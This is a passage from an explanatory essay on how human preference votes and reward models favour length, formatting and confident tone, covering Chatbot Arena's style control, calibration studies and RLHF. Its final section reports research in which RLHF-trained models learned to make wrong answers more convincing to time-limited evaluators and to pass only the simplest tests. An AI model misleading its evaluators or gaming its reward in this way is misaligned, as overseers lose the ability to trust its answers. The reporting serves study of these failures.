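Hosking and colleagues controlled the tone of the answers, so they knew how the texts differed. Public voting sites collect far more comparisons, but nobody controls the answers there, so researchers have to estimate the effect of length and formatting from the votes.

The best-known of these sites is Chatbot Arena. The research group LMSYS launched it in 2023, and it has since become a company, first named LMArena and now Arena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote before learning which models wrote them. Voters know what they wanted, as TREC's assessors usually do, but they don't have to check anything before voting.

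### Style control

The site ranks AI models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each one a single score for all its answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes an extension, style control, that adds a term for each of four surface features:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, lists and bold text. The g terms are coefficients that measure how strongly each difference affects votes. A regression finds the scores and coefficients that make the actual votes most probable. If voters favour the longer answer whichever model wrote it, the coefficient for length rises, and the scores of wordy models no longer include the advantage they get from length.

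LMSYS defines each difference as

z = normalize((feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B))

It measures length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The difference in length is divided by the sum, so the same gap counts for more between short answers. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 20/60, or about 0.33. The longer WD-40 answer is four times the length of the other, so it would get (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6 whatever their exact lengths. The post doesn't describe the normalising step. The usual choice is to divide by the standard deviation, which makes one unit a typical difference between two answers on the site. The calculations below assume this.

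LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Suppose models A and B have equal scores and their answers have the same formatting, but A's answer is one unit longer. A's chance of winning is then 1/(1 + exp(−0.249)), or 56 per cent instead of 50. A two-unit lead in length would raise it to 62 per cent, while a one-unit lead in lists alone would raise it to only 50.8 per cent. Length matters less when the models' scores are far apart. For example, one extra unit raises a 90 per cent chance to 92.

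The coefficient for lists more than triples when the regression omits length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then includes part of length's effect. Likewise, if long answers tend to have some merit that the regression omits, the coefficient for length will include part of that merit's effect.

### Which models moved

Style control changed the rankings considerably in the summer of 2024. The table gives some models' overall ranks, with ties allowed.

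| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini, had tied with much larger ones. On a subset of hard requests, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. A version of ChatGPT stayed first.

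Claude 3 Opus gained eight places when LMSYS controlled only for formatting and two when it controlled only for length, although length has a much larger coefficient. A model's change in rank also depends on how much its answers differ from other models' answers in length or formatting, and Claude 3 Opus presumably used little formatting.

LMSYS began looking at style because GPT-4o-mini ranked higher, and Claude lower, than people's experience suggested. The new ranking fits that experience better, but this is weak confirmation because the mismatch prompted the analysis.

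### Emoji and cheerfulness

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) added emoji and sentiment to Arena's regression. Arena counted the emoji in each response and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the chatbot's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Positive sentiment still had a strong effect when Arena left length and formatting out of the regression.

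Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. Neutral responses lost to every tone except negative. Very negative responses beat merely negative ones 65 per cent of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants a harsh answer. These win rates are not adjusted for which model wrote the response. Arena also says that recent models seem more expressive than earlier ones, so positive responses may have won partly because better models wrote them.

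According to its description of its leaderboard data, Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The right controls can differ by task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search, because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat.

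Arena has also found other influences on votes. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons between two models. In these, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. In May 2026 Arena added a term for each of these influences to its regression, which can include a term for any feature that someone thinks to count. For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, Arena now uses measures of behaviour, such as how often users download the resulting files, as well as preference votes.

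### Do researchers care less about length?

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of regression to more than 20,000 votes by researchers, who had asked questions about the scientific literature. It compares its length coefficient with those from three sites with broader audiences. The last column converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer one unit longer wins when the models are otherwise equal.

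| Site | What voters ask about | Length coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Anything | 0.25 | 56% |
| Vision Arena | Images | 0.27 | 57% |
| Search Arena | Anything, answered with a web search | 0.33 | 58% |
| SciArena | Scientific literature | 0.141 | 54% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that SciArena has less length bias and more reliable votes. This may be because expertise reduces the influence of length. A chemist reading about catalysts can often tell whether an extra paragraph adds anything, and so has less need to judge by length.

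But other differences between the sites could produce the same result. Both models on SciArena work from the same set of retrieved papers, so a longer answer may have less to add. Zhao and colleagues also strip out formatting. On Chatbot Arena, controlling for formatting lowered the length coefficient only from 0.267 to 0.249, but removing formatting may lower it further, because a long answer without headings or lists is tiring to read.

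The coefficients are also hard to compare if each site measures length differences in its own standard deviations, because each coefficient then depends on how much answer lengths vary as well as on how voters react to length. For example, if relative lengths varied just over half as much on SciArena as on Chatbot Arena, voters who reacted to length in the same way on both sites would produce a coefficient of about 0.14 on SciArena.

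Education alone doesn't seem to remove the preference. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally asked its users to compare two answers. Of these users, 88.6 per cent had a college degree and more than half had a graduate or professional one. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other still won 67 per cent of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 per cent. These are raw win rates, so long answers may have won partly because better models wrote more of them. A law degree also doesn't help someone judge an answer about arthritis. A convincing test of whether expertise reduces the preference would give the same pairs of answers to people who know the subject and people who don't.

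### Answers with deliberate flaws

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how much raters mind particular faults, which can't be measured from votes on ordinary answers. Crowdworkers, experts and language models compared machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

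Marking down a short answer is reasonable if it leaves out something the user needs. Prioritizing grammar is harder to defend. An ungrammatical warning against WD-40 would serve a person with arthritis better than fluent instructions for using it. The result also depends on how serious each flaw was, since a wrong date in a history answer may do less harm than a missing explanation. Still, the order fits how easily raters can spot the flaws by reading.

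As a remedy, Wu and Aji had judges rate answers separately on several dimensions instead of giving one overall score. This significantly improved the language models' evaluations, particularly of factual accuracy, but not the crowdworkers'. The models had probably learned some of the facts but given them too little weight. A crowdworker who doesn't know whether a claim is true still has to guess when asked about accuracy separately.

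### Chosen answers that are hardly longer

In some preference datasets, the chosen responses are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) analysed Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, which has about 160,000 pairs in its training set. The chosen responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a gap of under 2 per cent.

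That percentage probably understates the gap, because the sample rows that Oprea and Bâra print contain whole conversations, in which everything before the last reply is the same on both sides. For the same data, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, report an average of 79.6 tokens for preferred answers and 75.7 for the others, a gap of about 5 per cent. The absolute difference is about the same in both results, since 3.9 tokens of English are roughly 16 characters. The percentages differ only because they compare that difference with different amounts of text.

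Even 5 per cent is small, but we should expect a modest average gap. Shorter answers often win, so a coefficient of 0.25 would make the chosen answer longer on average by only about an eighth of the standard deviation of the length difference within pairs. Answer lengths in Anthropic's data have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens. If the two lengths in each pair were unrelated, a length effect like Chatbot Arena's would make chosen answers about 13 tokens longer on average than rejected ones, over three times the actual gap.

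The workers may therefore have cared less about length than Arena's voters do, or they may rarely have seen answers that differed much in length. Oprea and Bâra found that the length difference was close to zero in most pairs. The data also include comparisons for harmlessness, where a brief refusal may be the better answer. Even a small average gap may still affect training, as a model that Park and colleagues trained on these preferences wrote answers about twice as long.

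Tone had even less influence than length. The correlation with being chosen was 0.017 for sentiment and −0.007 for markers of politeness. Both are practically zero, whereas Chatbot Arena showed large differences between tones. The influence of a surface feature evidently depends on the answers and the people comparing them, so a coefficient from one site may not apply elsewhere.

### Wider scope or more words

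Search engineers dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s. An engine that counts matching words favours long documents, because a page twice as long tends to mention a search term such as "arthritis" about twice as often. In 1994, Stephen Robertson and Stephen Walker described two hypotheses about long documents. The scope hypothesis is that a long document covers more ground, like several short ones joined together, while the verbosity hypothesis is that it covers the same ground in more words.

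An engine should correct fully for length if long documents are merely verbose, and not at all if they are long because of their scope. Most collections contain both kinds. BM25, the word-matching method behind the baseline in TREC's health track, allows for this with a setting b between 0 and 1:

adjusted count = count / (1 − b + b × length / average length)

A page of twice the average length that mentions arthritis ten times gets credit for all ten mentions when b is 0, about seven when b is 0.5, and five when b is 1. Engineers can try different values and keep the one that best matches assessors' relevance judgements. Assessors can see whether a long document contains a usable passage, so their judgements are evidence of whether its length deserved credit.

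The same two hypotheses apply to an assistant's answers. Suppose someone doubles the length of the short, correct answer about WD-40. If the new sentences mention the risk of pneumonia from inhaling the spray and suggest a treatment with better evidence, the answer has a wider scope and a rater is right to prefer it. If they only repeat the warning in other words, the answer is more verbose and takes longer to read for no benefit.

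But wider scope is a fair reason to prefer an answer only if the extra material is correct and useful. The long answer that recommended WD-40 covered more than the short one, but the extra material was wrong. Raters can judge summaries more easily because they have the original post. According to Park and colleagues' figures, the preferred Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* were about 8 per cent longer than the others. Raters probably preferred some of the longer summaries because they left less out.

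Votes alone can't show how much of the preference for length is of each kind. Suppose each extra unit of length brings k units of useful content on average. Voters reward content at a rate a and length itself at a rate d. A regression that records length but not content will estimate roughly

g = a × k + d

If g is 0.25, voters may be responding only to the useful content (ak = 0.25, d = 0), only to the number of words (ak = 0, d = 0.25), or to some mixture of the two. All of these produce the same pattern of votes for and against longer answers, so more votes would give a more precise value of g without showing how it divides between ak and d.

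This affects how to read a ranking with style control. If model X beats model Y 60 per cent of the time and X's answers are typically one unit longer, removing the effect of length at Chatbot Arena's rate reduces X's win rate to about 54 per cent. That figure is fairer if the extra length was padding, but if it was correct and useful information, the control has penalised X for providing it. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may go together, for example when showing its working makes a model's answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

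Scale AI had the same difficulty with loading time. Its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to arrive, even after it controlled for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought. When it controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second place to seventh. Yet in Scale AI's direct comparisons, Claude models that reasoned first did better on the harder requests than the same models without the extra reasoning, so the control may have removed some credit that was deserved.

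An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding words but no content to an answer and seeing whether it wins more votes. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Such a trial would show whether voters reward added words alone, but someone would still have to check whether the extra content in ordinary long answers is correct.

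## Confident tone and the errors it hides

Tone is a more direct cue to correctness than length. "WD-40 definitely helps" and "WD-40 might help" express different degrees of certainty about the same claim, so a reader who can't check the claim has reason to consider the wording.

Linguists call expressions such as "definitely" and "I'm certain" strengtheners, and expressions such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure" weakeners or hedges. A plain statement, such as "WD-40 helps arthritis", contains neither.

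### Calibration

Speakers are calibrated if the certainty they express matches how often they are right. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of the answers with 90 per cent confidence, and 40 of those (80 per cent) are right. It gives the other 50 with 60 per cent confidence, and 30 of those (60 per cent) are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighted by size:

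ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |confidence − accuracy|

Here it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05. A perfectly calibrated speaker scores 0.

An assistant that claims 70 per cent confidence every time and is right 70 per cent of the time also scores 0, although its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore add a second measure, AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The assistant in the earlier example scores about 0.62.

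### What readers do with confidence

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people obscure questions about capital cities. For each question, participants saw only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. When the reply contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90 per cent of the time. They relied on the reply nearly 90 per cent of the time both when it expressed certainty and when it was a plain statement. An assistant can therefore sound certain just by leaving out any sign of doubt.

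Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the task with 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 openings in English and 30 in the other language. Separately, the researchers had three language models answer thousands of multiple-choice exam questions and express certainty or doubt each time. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the strongest and weakest models.

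| Language | How often people relied on strengtheners | GPT-4o: confident answers that were wrong | GPT-4o: risk | Llama 3.1 8B: confident answers that were wrong | Llama 3.1 8B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 38.0 | 25.2 |
| French | 54.5 | 16.0 | 8.7 | 62.7 | 34.2 |
| German | 61.9 | 15.4 | 9.5 | 76.8 | 47.5 |
| Japanese | 78.9 | 14.9 | 11.7 | 69.6 | 55.0 |

The risk is the chance that a confident answer is wrong multiplied by the chance that a person relies on it. This assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. That had to be true in the experiment because nobody saw the answers. Real readers would sometimes notice a mistake, so the figures are probably too high for subjects people know something about.

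GPT-4o was somewhat more likely to be right when it used confident wording. In English, its answers were correct about 81 per cent of the time overall and 89 per cent of the time when they included a strengthener. Confident wording was almost no guide to accuracy for the small Llama model, which scored 59 per cent overall and 62 per cent with a strengthener.

In Japanese, where speakers hedge more, most of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt were hedges. These hedges may protect Japanese readers less than we might expect, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. They seem to have treated some hedges as politeness.

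People in these experiments saw almost nothing except the tone, but Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants whole explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model had internally assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

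The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the useful information about reliability in those probabilities did not reach them. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions, since the researchers deliberately included many that were hard for the models, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. The gap in AUC is more convincing because both AUCs were measured on the same answers.

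In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's confidence rose and fell with phrases such as "I am sure" and "I am not sure", as it should. Long explanations (medians of 64 to 115 words) also produced more confidence than short ones (24 to 34 words), which produced more than a bare statement of the answer and its stated certainty. Yet people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (0.54) than with the bare statements (0.57). Votes on Chatbot Arena could not show whether people liked length itself or useful content, but in this experiment the extra words raised confidence without helping people judge correctness.

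Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates from cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's calibration and AUC improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. They could better tell which answers were doubtful, but didn't know enough to replace them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar result from another experiment, in which displayed confidence scores calibrated people's trust without improving their decisions. A rater choosing between two answers has a slightly easier job than these participants, because the rater only needs to know which answer is more doubtful.

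### Programmers and ChatGPT in 2023

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with the accepted answers on the forum Stack Overflow. The free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and 52 per cent of its answers contained incorrect information. That figure is out of date because current models are far better at programming, but the study still shows how people missed errors that they had the tools to find.

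Twelve programmers rated 56 pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. They could search the web and run code, and each tested code from at least one answer. They still failed to recognise incorrect answers 39 per cent of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect.

When asked what had misled them, seven of the twelve mentioned logical, insightful explanations and thorough, readable solutions. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise. A statistical test found no significant link between expertise and missed errors, but with so few people, only a strong link would have shown up. Ten named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, which suggests that they chose wrong answers because they hadn't noticed the errors, not because they didn't care about them. Hosking and colleagues'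 regression had left this question open.

A separate analysis of 2,000 pairs of answers found that ChatGPT used about 10 per cent fewer tentative words than people did, with no significant difference in words expressing certainty. That fits the finding that readers take plain statements as certain. But ChatGPT's answers were also longer, more polite and better organised, so the study can't show how much tone contributed. Hosking and colleagues varied tone, and their raters reported fewer factual errors in the more assertive texts.

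### How doubt loses votes

Suppose one answer reads "I'm not certain, but I don't think WD-40 helps arthritis", and the other reads "WD-40 lubricates the joint and eases stiffness". A rater who judges by tone will choose the second. The preference label then counts against both the wording and the content of the first answer, and a reward model trained on enough such labels learns to penalise honest uncertainty.

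Zhou and colleagues looked for a penalty on hedging in four datasets used to train a public reward model, one of them synthetic. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95 per cent compared with 2.72 per cent. The labels therefore show a small bias against hedges but no bias in favour of strengtheners.

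The reward model trained on these datasets reacted much more strongly. Given a question about a capital city, it scored plain openings 4.03 on average, openings with strengtheners 0.82 and hedged openings −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would be preferred 99.7 per cent of the time. However, the openings contained no answer, so the test is weak evidence of the size of the penalty in complete replies.

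The labels may also be biased against hedged texts because those texts contained more errors. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express certainty or doubt, 53 per cent of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32 per cent of those that hedged.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score from 0 to 3 and the other with a random score from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was originally the better or the worse of its pair. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested significantly preferred wrong answers that were direct. The models' accuracy at picking the correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when that answer expressed uncertainty.

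Assistants trained on such scores tend to claim more confidence. Leng and colleagues found that models trained with human preferences gave mostly high confidence scores, while earlier versions of the same models gave a wider range of scores. The effect on calibration is less clear. They conclude that ordinary RLHF makes it worse, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. In all nine, the model had also become more accurate, which lowers calibration error when a model is nearly always confident.

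RLHF may not be the only cause. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model commits to an answer, it goes on to produce text that fits it, however doubtful the answer was. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports this idea with its finding that models were significantly better calibrated about an answer when it appeared in the user's message than when it appeared as their own. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced high stated confidence to a small set of components inside the models, which responded to the chosen answer largely regardless of whether it was correct. It suggests that training after the initial stage may strengthen this tendency.

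Leng and colleagues also tried to remove the penalty. One of their two methods strips the confidence statement from an answer, scores what is left, and then adjusts the score:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (c − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the stripped answer, the average is a running average of recent scores, and c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 if its stated confidence is 90 per cent and loses 0.6 if it is 20 per cent. For an answer 1 below average, the signs reverse. On a set of common-sense questions, this method cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error from 0.173 under ordinary RLHF to 0.046, with accuracy of about 77 per cent.

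But the method uses the reward model's score as a substitute for correctness. If the reward model has learned from raters to give a high score to the claim that WD-40 eases arthritis, the adjustment will reward the assistant for making that claim with great confidence.

Developers can also change the labelling instructions. A rubric in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) puts "Confidently Incorrect" at the bottom of the scale and correct but uncertain answers second from the top. An answer can therefore express honest doubt and still score well, as long as the judge knows which answers are correct.

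### When confidence is worth trusting

Trusting a confident speaker can be reasonable. Suppose two calibrated assistants, whose errors are independent, disagree about a question and exactly one of them is right. If one is 90 per cent confident and the other 60 per cent, the odds in favour of the first are 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or six to one. A rater who can't check the answers should choose the more confident one, and will be right about 86 per cent of the time.

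Zhou and colleagues tested how well people use this kind of confidence. In a game of 50 rounds, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one. When strengtheners always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, participants chose correctly 97 per cent of the time, although they were unlikely to know the capitals themselves.

A different group saw five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. In the remaining 30 rounds the wording was reliable again, but this group made the correct choice only 86 per cent of the time. A third group, which had seen five right answers with hedges, recovered to 98 per cent, so overconfidence harmed later choices more than needless doubt did.

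As with length, training on raters' votes can make confident wording a less reliable cue, because an assistant can use it as easily in wrong answers as in right ones.

Hedges help only if they appear in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges placed exactly on an AI's wrong turns with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty. Only the first kind helped people decide which turns to accept. The second kind fell on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Warnings can also discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which one form of structured uncertainty display led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the display instead.

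### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Developers can reward an assistant for how well its text informs readers, rather than for how much raters prefer it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, was trained in two stages. First, the model wrote several paragraphs on the same subject, and a stronger model merged them into one summary, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often. If 90 per cent of the drafts named the same band, for instance, the summary would give that band a probability of about 90 per cent. The small model then learned to write such summaries directly.

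In the second stage, the model wrote a paragraph related to a trivia question with a known answer. A separate reader model used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the reward was

reward = log(probability given to the correct answer)

Under this rule, a model earns the highest average reward by conveying its actual confidence. Suppose there are two possible answers and the one the model rates more likely is right 60 per cent of the time. The average reward is −0.67 if the model's text leads the reader to a 60–40 forecast, but −1.23 if it leads the reader to 95–5, because the penalty for a confident mistake outweighs the gains from being right.

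After training, the model described the book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples as *Treasure Island* with 75 per cent probability and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* with 15 per cent. Band and colleagues compared it with a version trained on the same questions for correctness alone, without statements of confidence. Human readers, told to ignore what they already knew, made forecasts from both:

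| Model | Accuracy of readers' forecasts | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for correctness | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Trained for linguistic calibration | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The first calibration error equals the share of wrong forecasts, as we would expect if readers were certain every time. The second model was only slightly more accurate, but its readers could tell much better when to doubt it.

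The improvement carried over to other subjects, though less completely. In tests with simulated readers, calibration error on biomedical questions fell from 0.620 to 0.342. On biographies, which the model had not trained on, it fell from 0.601 to 0.266, as measured by an automated check of individual claims. Accuracy on biographies rose from 40 to 47 per cent, but the researchers found that their calibrated models tended to make vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

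The method divides the work much as TREC did for health pages. The reader only has to work out which answers the text supports and how strongly, and an answer key shows which one is correct. The reward can't be computed without an answer key, so the method doesn't extend easily to questions without one, such as whether to change careers.

Calibration in this sense also depends on the reader. The trained model mostly used percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. But a model that used phrases such as "I think" could be calibrated for English readers and still mislead Japanese readers, who gave such hedges less weight.

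## What reward models learn from these votes, and what correction can undo

Most preference data don't record which answers are correct, so a reward model learns only from the raters' votes, and it lowers its loss by using whatever features predict them. Length and numbered lists are easy to detect in an answer on any subject. Correct medical advice is much harder to learn to recognise, and recognising it helps predict votes only to the extent that the raters recognised it too.

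### From a slight preference to a habit

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train many of the best open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time.

A reward model that learned exactly this would score an answer with a list ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, higher. At this stage it has only recorded what the raters preferred. The exaggeration comes when an assistant trains on the scores. How far it goes depends on β, the strength of the RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the assistant that best balances reward against penalty:

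probability of answer y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(r(y) / β)

Here r(y) is the reward and ∝ means "proportional to". If answers with and without lists are otherwise equally good, training multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0.64/β). If the starting model uses lists in 20 per cent of its answers and β is 0.1, the odds would rise about 600-fold, and more than 99 per cent of answers would contain a list. Even the slight preference for jargon would raise the share of answers containing it from 20 to 59 per cent.

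Real training stops before it reaches this optimum, and other parts of the score reduce the effect. The calculation still shows how training can produce an assistant that almost never writes the plain answer, even though raters chose it a third of the time.

It doesn't take many labels to teach a reward model such a preference. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in format and the formatted one was always the winner. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs for each format, again identical in everything else:

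| Share of pairs added | Preferred the bold version | Preferred the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest share in the table is about 500 pairs at most. Real votes would probably require more pairs, because these all showed the same preference and nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them. In the first row, the reward model had no bold text in its training data but still mildly preferred it, so the preference probably came from the language model it was built on.

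Zhang and colleagues then used four reward models to train four versions of Llama 3 8B. For each request, the model wrote five answers and was trained on the contrast between the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring. Llama 3 8B already used a lot of bold text and lists before this training, and all four trained versions used more, including the one whose reward model was trained without added pairs.

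### Preferences that raters did not share

A reward model can also learn a preference that people don't have. To test for this, Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. For a question about the benefits of exercise, one version mentioned healthy blood pressure and the other "hemodynamic homeostasis". A language model added the feature to an answer and then rewrote the result to remove it, so the model had rewritten both versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the study used the majority view.

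The four reward models chose the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier one 60.1 per cent. People liked structure too, so the models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15 per cent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in more than half. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with the reward models'.

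Raters slightly favoured jargon in the training data, perhaps because technical terms appeared mostly in answers by models that knew the subject better. When the experiment separated the wording from the knowledge, people liked the jargon less, but the reward models still rewarded it.

A majority vote of three online workers is weak evidence of whether an answer is correct, but better evidence of whether readers like jargon, which is what this experiment needed. The three commercial language models that the team tested as judges also chose the flattering version more often than people did, 75 to 85 per cent of the time compared with about half. Preference data from such judges would pass that preference on to models trained on it.

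### How much of early RLHF was length

In the best-known early measurement, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences: human comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project, votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and machine-made preferences between dialogue replies.

RLHF raised both the reward and the length of answers. To separate the two, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also tried replacing the reward model with a formula that considered only length:

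reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

An answer of exactly the target length gets 1, and one of half that length gets 0.5. The win rates in the table are against the model before RLHF, as judged by language models.

| Preferences | Length before and after RLHF (tokens) | Share of reward gain within similar lengths | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
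| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all the gain in reward came from longer answers. A formula that used no human preference data did about as well as the reward model in all three settings.

The judges' liking for length explains only part of this. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model produced answers that averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of the time. The model trained on the length formula averaged only 118 tokens but won 56 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by describing more. These models were weak by current standards, and the proportions may be quite different today.

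### Persuasive answers under a time limit

Training on votes could also make wrong answers more convincing, which would be worse than wasting a reader's time with padding. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators on two tasks that had known answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could in principle check the answers by reading the passage, but hardly in the time allowed. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all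 the tests in the dataset, 34 on average.

The team used two small models, Llama 2 7B for reading and Deepseek Coder 7B for programming. For reading, it trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, it first watched evaluators work and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The team therefore set the reward to 1 for a program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset and 0 for any other. This crude rule correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

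Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which was which:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
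| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely changed. The last column includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so those later answers were more convincing but no more correct.
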